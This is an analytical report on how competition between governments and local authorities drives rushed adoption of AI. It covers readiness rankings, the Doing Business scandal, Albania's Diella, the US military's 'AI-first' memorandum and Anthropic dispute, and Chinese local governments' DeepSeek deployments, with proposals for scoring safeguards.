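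People doubted the numbers before the scandal that ended the index. In 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, suggested that the Bank had manipulated the ranking to hurt Chile's socialist government, then withdrew the claim. In *Chart of the Week #3*, Sandefur and Wadhwa thought a conspiracy was unlikely but the numbers were still unreliable. They pointed out that the Bank boasted of countries designing reforms specifically to improve their rank.

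In August 2020 the Bank suspended the index after staff reported irregularities in the data for four countries. That December, the Bank recalculated those countries' positions as part of a review.

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

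The irregularities had helped China and, slightly, Saudi Arabia. They made no difference to the UAE's rank and cost Azerbaijan six places.

In September 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that staff had changed China's data under pressure from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, while the Bank was seeking its members' support for a capital increase. Georgieva, who by then led the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings, and the Fund's board kept her in the job. In Saudi Arabia's case, WilmerHale concluded that a Bank official had probably wanted to reward a country that paid the Bank for advice. The Bank abolished the index that September.

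Governments had reason to care about the result because the ranking was influential, and the Bank needed some of those governments as shareholders or clients. AI rankings can create similar conflicts. Oxford Insights' chief executive writes in the 2025 index that the company has supported many governments with their AI work, and it also invites governments to submit evidence for the next edition. There is no sign that it has favoured a client, and it corrected its December errors openly. But readers cannot check for favouritism without knowing which ranked governments have been clients.

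### Albania's AI minister

Some claims to be first are not based on an index. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet member responsible for public procurement, and promised that it would make government tenders free of corruption. Newspapers around the world reported that Albania had appointed the first AI minister.

Diella had launched that January as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helps people find services and obtain official documents. Its procurement role was still a plan, with decisions on tenders to be handed over to the system in stages. Judging tenders is much harder to test than issuing documents, because losing bidders can dispute what counts as the best offer and corrupt officials can shape a tender's terms before any software processes it.

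Diella is not legally a minister, because Albania's constitution reserves that office for people. The president's decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister". It is reassuring that a human answers for its decisions, but a company that lost a contract unfairly would have to complain about a system he had staked his reputation on.

The National Agency for Information Society, which runs e-Albania, built Diella with help from Microsoft. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors had the agency's director and her deputy placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations are not evidence that Diella made a bad decision, but they show a weakness in the original promise, since whoever controls the software, its data and its instructions can influence the result. In October, Rama had announced a further expansion, with 83 AI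 assistants for his party's members of parliament.

Despite the publicity, Albania came 85th in the Oxford ranking, scoring 23 out of 100 for policy capacity and 52 for governance. The ranking uses 69 indicators, so publicity sways it less than it sways newspaper coverage.

### What rankings do well

Rankings are useful partly because they also record what governments have neglected, while governments left to themselves announce their successes. The UN survey found that 77.5 per cent of the services it assessed were at least partly digital but only 27.4 per cent were fully available online. The World Bank found that 31 per cent of economies publish statistics on how citizens engage with government, and that few could provide strong evidence of how much people use their digital systems or how well those systems perform. Officials can use a poor score to get money for dull work, such as maintaining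 a data portal.

Separate scores are more useful for this purpose than a single rank. The UAE ranks 19th in the Oxford index, but that rank does not show that the country scores 97 for public sector adoption and only 43 for resilience, the pillar that includes monitoring new risks to safety and security. An Emirati official who wanted to slow a launch could cite that gap.

If governments change their rules to climb a ranking, as the Doing Business research suggests, they might also improve their safeguards to climb a ranking that measures those. The strong incentive would then help, provided that the measure is hard to satisfy on paper alone. With such a ranking, part of the reward for being first would depend on testing.

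### How an index could reward safeguards

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* describes an index component that gives points for oversight and ethics bodies and for transparency about algorithms, as well as for using AI. The component relies on a survey of governments and has no data for the United States or Germany, which did not take part. A government could also earn points for an oversight body that has never stopped a launch.

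Assessors could reward testing by asking for the test results of a few systems that affect people's rights, such as those for permits and benefits, and then running their own test cases. They must choose both the systems and the cases themselves, because an agency would otherwise submit its safest chatbot. They could also check whether the agency repeated its tests after the supplier updated the model.

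Incidents need more careful scoring, because if each published incident lowered a country's score, governments would do best to publish none. An index could instead give points for a public register that describes what went wrong and how the agency fixed it, and deduct points when journalists, courts or auditors uncover a serious incident that the register omits. Countries with a free press would then be more likely to lose points, so assessors would need to search harder where reporting is restricted, or leave those countries unscored.

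The number of successful appeals is misleading by itself. Suppose two countries each refuse 10,000 permits, 500 of them wrongly. Applicants win 400 appeals in the first country but only 20 in the second, where few people know how to appeal. A count of overturned decisions makes the first country look twenty times worse, although it corrected 80 per cent of its wrongful refusals and the second only 4 per cent. To calculate those percentages, independent reviewers would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody contested. This costs more than a questionnaire, but a few hundred files from one service would be enough to reveal a gap this wide.

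The formula used to combine scores also affects the ranking. In a simple average, a government can make up for poor safeguards by adopting more AI. A country with 90 for adoption and 20 for safeguards averages 55 and ranks above a country with 50 for each. If the index multiplied the two scores and took the square root, the first country would get 42 and the second 50. A government with weak safeguards would then raise its score most by strengthening them.

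Levy Yeyati proposes a more flexible index that would assess every country on the same foundations and let each one choose additional tracks, such as innovation or social resilience, to suit its priorities. A later version of the work, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), presents the index as a scorecard and outlines a pilot in Latin America and the Caribbean. This flexibility would help countries with useful, low-cost systems that the usual indicators miss. But a government in a hurry would choose the innovation track, so the foundations assessed in every country should include testing and appeals.

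The World Bank learned a similar lesson from the failure of its Doing Business ranking. The successor, Business Ready, scores a country's rules separately from how they work in practice, and asks companies about their experience of them. For government AI, the equivalent would ask people whose applications were refused whether they got a reason, whether they could reach an official, and how long it took to correct a mistake.

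## The US military: deployment speed as a measure of success

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of War (the current name of the Defense Department), ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". In a memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he described military AI as a race that the United States leads and must keep leading. Emirati ministers also want to be first, but Hegseth gave rivalry as the reason for the timetable. The memorandum is therefore unusually direct evidence that competition between states can lead a government to set speed targets.

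Hegseth launched seven "pace-setting projects" and gave each six months to produce a first demonstration. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Another, GenAI.mil, is a website meant to give all three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models. It began in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and a month later Hegseth announced that it would add xAI's Grok, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

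These projects carry very different risks. A mistake by an agent that selects targets could kill people. Other uses are less dangerous. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in June that staff use GenAI.mil to help draft reports that Congress requires (ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* (2026)). An error in one of these reports could mislead legislators, but an official can correct the draft before sending it.

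### Slowness and "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth did not estimate either risk, and which is greater surely depends on the system. Keeping a drafting assistant from three million people because it sometimes misstates a figure would waste a great deal of time, but a few weeks of testing a targeting agent might prevent a disaster. The length of the delay also matters, and "not moving fast enough" could describe either a two-week test or a two-year approval process.

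Whatever a secretary thinks of the risks, the law of war still requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters, take feasible precautions and refrain from attacks that they expect to cause excessive civilian harm. To judge whether an attack meets those standards, a commander needs to know how often a system mistakes, for example, a bus for a missile launcher. The legal duty is much harder to fulfil if nobody has measured that error rate.

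### Budgets that follow speed

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's use of AI, must measure how quickly each of the seven projects deploys and updates its systems. Hegseth also told every military service, combatant command and defence agency to pick at least three more projects to follow the first seven. The CDAO ranks this larger group by "speed and impact" and reports to senior officials every month. It also measures how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and future funding depends mainly on those results. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

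These measures create pressure to cut testing short. Suppose two teams build similar tools for recognising targets. The first demonstrates its tool after four months, while the second spends another four months testing in bad weather and against decoys. The first team would lead the speed ranking during those extra months, even if its tool fails in fog.

Hegseth's scheme improves on the UAE's assessment of ministers by speed in one respect, because it also measures the effect on missions. If the CDAO includes false alarms and missed targets in that measure, a team with a reliable tool could earn a larger budget. Usage is a poorer measure, because soldiers may use a bad tool on a superior's orders. The metrics don't change any legal duties, so a manager can still delay a project for a legally required test, but the project may fall in the ranking.

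### New models within 30 days

Hegseth directed the CDAO to make arrangements with suppliers so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This ability is now a primary criterion for buying models. Fast deployment has benefits, because a newer model may be more accurate and harder to attack. The wording leaves some discretion, since the department must be able to install a model within 30 days but doesn't have to switch every system to it.

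Rapid deployment could weaken the safeguard of retesting each application when its model changes. A new model may be better on average and still do worse at one military task, such as reading a particular kind of radar image. If 100 applications relied on one model and each took one tester a week to check, the department would need about 23 full-time testers to finish within 30 days. It could test the most dangerous applications first and keep them on the old model until they passed with the new one, but Hegseth's complaint that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old" makes that delay harder to defend.

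The law still requires the department to secure its information systems, however new the model is. It also requires operational testing before a major weapons programme moves to full production. Planning software or an intelligence tool may fall outside that testing requirement, in which case the department's own policies matter more.

### What the department can waive

Hegseth listed testing, certification, security approvals and contracting among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Some waivers would do little harm. For example, if one office has already established that a program is secure, another may gain nothing by repeating the checks.

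But many of the department's AI safeguards are not statutes. Its ethical principles and the six tenets of "Responsible AI", which include oversight and testing, come from memoranda. Its rule that autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force comes from a departmental directive. As Hegseth worded it, the board's authority appears to cover that directive too. Hegseth did not require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders may not learn which safeguards it has removed.

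The same official is responsible for removing barriers and for the office that promotes safeguards. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board to remove barriers and has supervised the CDAO since August 2025. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division must both test systems rigorously and streamline rules. Abu Dhabi's AI officers have a similar conflict of duties, though an American targeting system can do far more damage than a permit tool.

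In the last provision, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers cannot forbid uses that the law allows. This removes a check that came from outside the chain of command. The law of war, constitutional limits on searches and privacy statutes still apply, but US law has no general ban on fully autonomous weapons, so the main restriction on them is the department's own policy. If the department relaxed that policy, a supplier bound by the clause would have to accept the newly permitted uses.

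Hegseth also redefined responsible AI in a speech at SpaceX that month. He said it meant "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and within the law, as Lopez reports. The memorandum requires the CDAO to bring existing guidance into line, which could mean revising the older tenets.

### What Congress's auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Department of Defense's safeguards in *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (14 October 2026). In 2022, the department adopted a plan with 64 lines of work, such as developing tools and processes for applying its ethical principles. Of the 64, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026.

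Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that a 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including an AI ethicist. Only three were filled as of February 2026, and the CDAO told auditors that it was unlikely to hire more staff while it reorganised. The Pentagon's council for coordinating this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have eased (Military Times).

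GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects' tasks included identifying targets, processing surveillance and supporting tactical decisions. Six officials said their teams had identified operational risks, and four said theirs had not. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. Seven expected continuous monitoring after deployment, while three did not know whether there would be any (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)).

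The survey also found that most of the projects had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that some were at an early stage (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). An official who does not know whether a system will have monitoring may not have reached that decision yet. The same answer would be much more worrying a week before deployment.

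Ten projects are too few to show how common these gaps are. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. If GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The sample was not random, so the uncertainty is greater still. The survey does show that the gaps exist, and it helps to explain some of them. Bot Mutiny reports that a Marine Corps official said Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, and that an Air Force official said suppliers' proprietary models were not transparent enough.

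### Most of the shortfalls are older than the memorandum

It would be easy to read GAO's findings as the result of Hegseth's drive for speed, but most of the problems began earlier.

| Shortfall | Before the memorandum | Since the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for AI staff | GAO made recommendations in December 2023 | Recommendations still open in May 2026 |
| Responsible AI posts | Ten authorised in 2023 | Three filled in February 2026, with more hiring unlikely |
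| Coordinating council | No meetings from late 2024 to August 2025 | Meeting again, but without a charter |
| Plan of 2022 | 64 lines of work | 29 incomplete in April 2026 |
| Gaps in the ten projects | Survey ran from June to August 2025 | No repeat survey |

Before Hegseth took office, the department's inspector general had also made recommendations to the CDAO after evaluating how it governs and buys AI. Part of the problem is therefore ordinary neglect, as when a busy office postpones meetings and leaves posts empty.

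The memorandum may still have made the department less likely to fix these problems. An office that must report on speed every month has little reason to make its next hire an ethicist. In September, Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that they were concerned agencies had put adoption ahead of effective governance. The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report. GAO could learn much more about the memorandum's effect by surveying the same ten projects again to check whether tests had become shorter or monitoring plans had disappeared.

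### The strategic case for speed

Hegseth's argument is stronger than the phrase about imperfect alignment suggests. Commercial models improve so quickly that software can be out of date by the time it clears an approval process designed for ships and aircraft. Soldiers also discover faults that testers miss, so a force that adopts AI earlier can learn and improve sooner. The memorandum calls for feedback "within days not years". Gans makes a similar case for learning through civilian use.

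In war, an advantage in speed may also compound, because a force that identifies targets and moves its units faster can disrupt an opponent's plans before they are complete. Drones and cyberattacks may leave too little time for a large staff to consider each response. A rival that gains such an advantage may win a battle or become more willing to start one, and the losing side would benefit little from having tested its systems carefully. A state that slows down alone also cannot be sure that its rival will do the same.

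This argument is most persuasive in the case of China. Its government wrote in a 2019 defence white paper that warfare was moving towards greater use of AI, and its armed forces have sought AI for drones, intelligence analysis and command. GAO says more generally that US adversaries and competitors are investing heavily in AI. But it is hard to tell from plans, purchases and parades how well a system works in combat, or how many units have it. Hegseth did not name China in the unclassified memorandum or estimate what any rival had deployed, though the classified annex may contain better evidence.

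Uncertainty about China can support either speed or caution. It gives planners a reason to hurry, but the United States hurried for the same reason in the missile race of the 1950s, when it greatly overestimated the Soviet arsenal. Hegseth also says the United States is already ahead. If so, it could use some of its lead for testing, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a larger lead allows more safety.

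### An unreliable system is not an advantage

The main reply to Hegseth is that speed matters, but deploying untested systems is not a way to achieve it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Testing shows commanders what a system can do and when to ignore it. The department made much the same argument in 2022, saying that responsible AI would speed up adoption by overcoming hesitancy.

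A detection system can seem accurate even when most of its alerts are false. Suppose a system scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It detects 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the other vehicles. It would then flag 90 launchers and 198 harmless vehicles, so more than two-thirds of its alerts would be false. A commander who trusted every alert would waste weapons, reveal the force's position and perhaps kill civilians. Knowing the error rate, the commander could instead send each alert to an analyst, which would still leave only 288 vehicles to check rather than 10,000.

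Rushed deployment can also spread one weakness across many units. If they all install the same new model within weeks, an enemy who finds a way to fool it can fool every unit's copy. And soldiers who have seen a tool fail may stop using it even after engineers have fixed it.

This reply doesn't justify unlimited testing. In a war, a flawed system can be better than none, provided that its users know the flaws, and no laboratory can reproduce every battlefield. The practical disagreement is about how much testing the department can do without falling behind, which depends partly on how many testers it employs. More testers, and tools that work on classified networks, would make careful deployment faster, so the seven empty posts are a problem even by Hegseth's standard.

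### Can a supplier impose limits on a state?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the department would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the department wanted access for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). The negotiations failed, and in March 2026 Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred its products from the department's contracts.

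Anthropic challenged both decisions in court, with different results. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the department on one of them and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The department had made that decision under a law about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one. The law behind that decision covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that the department did not need to show hostile intent.

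The D.C. Circuit majority pointed to researchers at one agency whose questions Claude would not answer, and to a potential operation that Anthropic had called a breach of its terms of use. The department feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The court still found a risk because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The department had also skipped procedures the law requires before such a decision, but the court considered this a harmless error (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply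 Chain Under FASCSA*).

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The ban upheld in September remains in force.

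So far, the dispute suggests that a single supplier cannot impose limits on a state that has other suppliers. The department could turn to Google and xAI, while Anthropic lost business with the department and its contractors. The ruling may let the government exclude other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Suppliers could achieve more if they all insisted on the same limits, but any one of them might then win contracts by dropping those limits.

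The department has a reasonable objection to limits of this kind. Voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and a commander cannot safely depend on a tool whose maker may object to a lawful operation. Anthropic's position is also reasonable, since a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, and the law gives limited protection against the uses Anthropic wanted to exclude. Congress could settle the question by writing limits into law, as Senator Reed has urged in general terms. Those limits would apply whichever supplier the department chose, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them.

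Suppliers can still help by disclosing what they know. In October the department issued contract guidance on "unbiased AI" that lets officials ask for information about a model's training, evaluations and safeguards. One provision gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a notice about a faulty output (MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*). The guidance is about truthfulness and political neutrality, but officials could use similar clauses to demand error rates for target recognition, which would address the Air Force's complaint about models it cannot inspect.

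## China: local governments' adoption of DeepSeek and Beijing's guidelines

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that anyone could download and run on their own computers. By early March, 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek, according to a Chinese think tank's count cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025). These local governments were competing largely with one another, whereas US officials justify haste in military AI by pointing to foreign rivals such as China. The central government, to which they answer, encouraged the race and later tried to restrain parts of it.

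### From one district to 72 governments

Longgang, a district of the southern technology hub Shenzhen, was among the first local governments to adopt DeepSeek. In early February it connected R1 to systems that support more than 20,000 civil servants, according to Shenzhen Government Online. On 16 February Shenzhen offered DeepSeek to all its districts and departments. Guangzhou, the provincial capital, deployed the model at about the same time. Shenzhen's website called Shenzhen the first city in the country to announce DeepSeek in government services, while *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (Jiang, Li and Yuan, 2025) described Guangzhou as "pioneering" its use.

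Governments used DeepSeek for very different tasks. Beijing used it to advise companies on registration. Guiyang, a provincial capital in the south-west, added it to a chatbot, a complaints hotline and an emergency dispatch system that can recommend first aid. In Zhengzhou, the city's Communist Party chief told senior officials to make full use of AI in decisions. Dang (2025) reported that officials had never before been urged to adopt a particular technology. Bad first-aid advice could kill someone, while a bad answer about company registration wastes an afternoon. The count of 72 governments that had adopted DeepSeek is a poor guide to how much they relied on it.

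Officials could hardly have learned from other cities' results within five weeks, so imitation and competition are more likely explanations. However, a cheap and capable model became available to every city at the same time, and many would have tried it regardless of what other cities did. Local governments were also used to buying such software. The *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, an earlier survey by the state research institute CAICT, listed more than 50 large models that provincial and local governments had deployed.

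### Futian's "AI civil servants"

In mid-February Futian, another Shenzhen district, announced 70 "AI employees", which newspapers soon called AI civil servants. Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (2025) explains in a fact sheet that the 70 are user accounts, which staff use for 240 kinds of task. The software corrects the format of documents, assigns work to departments and identifies companies the district might attract. It also turns interview records into first drafts of law-enforcement documents, where an invented detail could do serious harm.

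The district said the software corrected formats with more than 95 per cent accuracy and cut checking time by 90 per cent, according to Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees and first national AI goverance regulations* (2025). It also said accuracy in processing public requests rose from 70 to 95 per cent. If that is right, mistakes fell from 300 to 50 in every thousand requests, a real benefit to residents. But the figures come from the district's own launch announcement, and outsiders cannot check them without knowing which requests it tested and who judged the answers.

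Shenzhen's chatbot answers residents directly. In tests, it answered nearly 90 per cent of questions correctly, so about one answer in ten was wrong.

Regulations that Futian district issued in September 2024 bar AI tools used by staff from making decisions independently. The tools' output takes effect only after a "human guardian" confirms it, and a district official told Human Resources Online that the guardian bears full responsibility. When residents commented on the draft regulations, Futian's human resources bureau replied that departments would assess each system regularly, stop using those that did badly, and be able to shut one down in an emergency.

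Responsibility gives guardians a reason to check carefully, but they also need time. If checking a document takes 90 per cent less time, a manager may expect an official to handle ten times as many. In one district of Guiyang, an official who reviews business licences online handles 70 to 80 applications a day, according to People's Daily (2026). That is about six minutes each over an eight-hour day. An official with so little time will probably accept the recommendation already on the screen.

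Futian's software now makes such recommendations. On 6 March 2026 the district released a second version, with agents that divide a job into steps and carry them out. When a business wants to change its hygiene licence, an agent downloads and checks seven documents, then writes a report with recommended conclusions for staff. According to *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0* (Wei, 2026), this takes minutes instead of up to a working day.

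Wei also says the agents are capable of "autonomous decision-making", which the 2024 regulations appear to forbid. That description is compatible with the regulations if an agent chooses only its next step and an official decides on the licence. Futian could publish how often guardians reject a recommendation, to show that officials do make the decisions. If guardians rejected 1 per cent of recommendations and an independent audit found that 5 per cent were wrong, their confirmation would be mostly a formality.

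Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court divides the work similarly. Its AI system drafts the written judgment after the judge has decided the outcome, and it had helped produce 160,000 documents by March 2025. The average case now closes 38 days sooner, and the appeal rate has fallen by 24 per cent. Fewer appeals could mean that the judgments are better, or only that they are more persuasively written.

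### Why local leaders hurry

Higher levels of the Communist Party decide which local leaders to promote, so a mayor has more reason to please superiors than to please residents. Superiors reward economic growth in particular, and *China's energy security + Postponed Trump-Xi meeting*, a briefing by the German research institute MERICS, notes that Beijing has long struggled to control officials who put local growth first. An AI project lets a leader both promise growth and show support for a national priority. The party secretary of Guangxi, which has little AI industry, said the region "cannot be absent" from the sector, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

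A local project benefits its sponsors more if Beijing chooses it as a national model. Shenzhen's social security bureau planned a tool to advise roughly 500,000 people involved in labour disputes. The bureau had not yet built the tool when it wrote, in Shenzhen's list of government AI projects, that other provinces could adopt it quickly.

Shenzhen also pays developers up to 5 million yuan (about US$700,000) for a government AI product. The Shenzhen Municipal Government's guide for applicants, *2025年深圳市政务人工智能开放场景应用专项资金申请指南* (2025), lists usefulness, novelty and ease of copying elsewhere as criteria. The city pays only for products already in use, which is better than paying for announcements. But assessors may consult safety tests and don't have to, so a developer in a hurry has little reason to pay for thorough ones.

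### Quick announcements and slow use

The best evidence that competition led governments to adopt DeepSeek for show comes from people who sold the equipment. Many local governments bought "all-in-one machines", servers with DeepSeek already installed. In ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, summarised a Chinese journalist's interviews with the sellers. Early buyers, including local governments, mostly wanted to "check a box" and boast that they had adopted DeepSeek. From April 2025, enquiries fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Only one leading vendor reported repeat sales, of two machines to a research institute.

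These are salespeople's impressions of one product. A city that runs DeepSeek on a shared government cloud doesn't need a machine, and a satisfied buyer may not need a second one within months. But the interviews give good reason to doubt that "fully deployed" meant heavily used. The Jamestown Foundation similarly found that the provinces' rush into AI had duplicated effort and wasted resources, as happened earlier with solar panels and electric vehicles, though its criticism is mainly about building AI industries.

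Competition therefore seems to have sped up purchases and announcements more than everyday use. An unused system wastes money but doesn't affect decisions about residents, such as whether to grant a permit. The danger to residents grows if a leader who has boasted about a system then orders staff to use it, whether or not it works.

### The "AI Plus" targets

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), told all provinces and ministries to spread AI through six fields, including industry, consumption and governance. It set targets for the use of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These targets cover the economy and society in general, and the State Council did not define what they are percentages of. It set no numerical target for government, calling only for AI's role in public governance to be "significantly enhanced" by 2027.

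China has no national equivalent of the UAE's 50 per cent target. The State Council wants AI in government to advance in a "safe, steady, and orderly" way. But a vague goal can still set off a race, because officials who do not know how much is enough may try to do more than their neighbours. The State Council also calls for promoting successful local examples and being more tolerant of failed experiments. Tolerance encourages officials to admit mistakes, but it also reduces the personal consequences of launching a system too soon.

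### What the central guidelines require

Two months later the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the state planning agency, the NDRC, issued rules specifically for government. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) list 13 suitable uses, from answering questions to assessing policies, and set conditions for all of them.

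| Subject | What departments should do | What the guidelines leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Keep AI in a "supportive" role, define its limits and assign safety duties | Which decisions an official must approve |
| Secrecy | Keep state secrets, work secrets and sensitive information out of unclassified models | How anyone outside government could check |
| Errors | Test before launch, warn users of limitations, label AI output, review content for the public and audit logs | Acceptable error rates, and any appeal for people harmed |
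| Duplication | Share models across a province; counties should not build their own | When a county may be an exception |

Beijing's guidelines require departments that serve the public to review what the AI produces, but having officials read it is only one of the suggested methods. Another is to check one model's answer with other models, which could miss an error that they all make. Futian's regulations are stricter because they require a person to confirm every output.

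The guidelines also encourage departments to explore AI agents, which are hard to keep in a supportive role. CAICT and Peking University (2025) defined government agents as systems that can make decisions independently and carry out tasks, and found that they were moving from trials to large-scale use. An agent can remain supportive if it has to stop before any step that affects a resident's rights, but the guidelines do not specify where it must stop.

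The rules on duplication are the most specific. Counties should "in principle" use the models of the government above them, and departments should avoid forced use and the "blind pursuit of technological leadership". Sharing a model could greatly reduce the work of testing. If a proper test takes ten staff-weeks, a hundred counties testing separately would need 1,000 staff-weeks, whereas their province could do the test once in ten. Each county would still have to check the local rules and records that it adds.

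Futian, a city district with the same administrative rank as a county, launched its own agent platform five months after the guidelines appeared. The district may still have complied with them, since an agent platform can run on a model that the city provides. Its launch shows how much discretion the guidelines' phrase "in principle" gives an ambitious district.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

The guidelines are intended as a "basic reference" and contain no penalties, but they instruct departments to obey older rules against "formalism", the party's term for work done for show. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (2023) wrote one set of these rules, on apps and chat groups that burden junior officials, and gave the authorities one to two years to deal with the worst problems.

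Central inspectors punish formalism. In a notice about three cases, the general office of the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection reported that the party chief of Sanhe, a city near Beijing, had lost the post after the city changed the colours of more than 1,800 shop signs. It also criticised Inner Mongolia's housing department for buying large screens that it mostly switched on for visitors. The department had also spent 12 million yuan on six information systems, some of which it abandoned as soon as they were finished. None of the three cases involved a language model, but a local leader who bought DeepSeek for show would have reason to fear similar punishment.

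The clearest restraint on AI itself came in March 2026, over security. OpenClaw, an open-source agent developed in the West, can operate a computer while its user is away. Government agencies and state companies received notices warning them not to install it on office devices, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. Reuters could not immediately verify the notices (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*).

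Local governments kept promoting OpenClaw despite the warnings. On 14 March, three days after Bloomberg's report, Longgang hosted an OpenClaw conference with the AI company Moonshot. Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* described local governments as scrambling to popularise it despite repeated central warnings. Promoting a tool to businesses is different from installing it on office computers, so Longgang may not have broken any rule. According to China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom*, there was no unified central policy at that point, and Beijing seemed to be tacitly allowing local experiments.

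Outsiders cannot tell whether the notices applied to Futian's system or whether anyone inspected it. China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026) described the district's new agents as equipped with OpenClaw, but Wei reported that a Shenzhen company had developed the core of the system independently.

### A central authority above the competitors

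Beijing can start or slow a race among local governments because it controls promotion, which their leaders want most. In the rush-or-test model, suppose that h, the share of harm that reaches officials, is 0.25. Officials then rush only if P, the reward for being first, is above 1. Publicity from a local success, worth 0.5, is not enough to make them rush. If the prospect of promotion adds 1.5, P rises to 2 and they rush. Beijing can withdraw that extra reward, or raise h by dismissing leaders whose projects fail. It can also order all local governments to slow down together, so that no city loses its place by testing.

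The usefulness of this power depends on what Beijing knows and wants. Local officials who want promotion have good reason to hide failures from their superiors. Beijing also wants to lead the world in AI, and Thome points out that its 2017 national plan made "first-mover advantage" a basic principle. It therefore has reason to stop wasteful projects without slowing adoption overall. Its best-documented interventions have protected secrets, security and public money. It has much less reason to pay attention when an official wrongly refuses a resident a licence on an AI agent's advice.

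Sovereign states have no such authority above them. Only a minister's own government can promote them for testing carefully or dismiss them for launching too soon. The State Council wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance. The UN can survey and rank governments, but it cannot order a member's immigration office to withdraw a faulty AI agent. States could give an international body that power by treaty, but each would have to consent, and the governments most eager to be first would have the least reason to consent.

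## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

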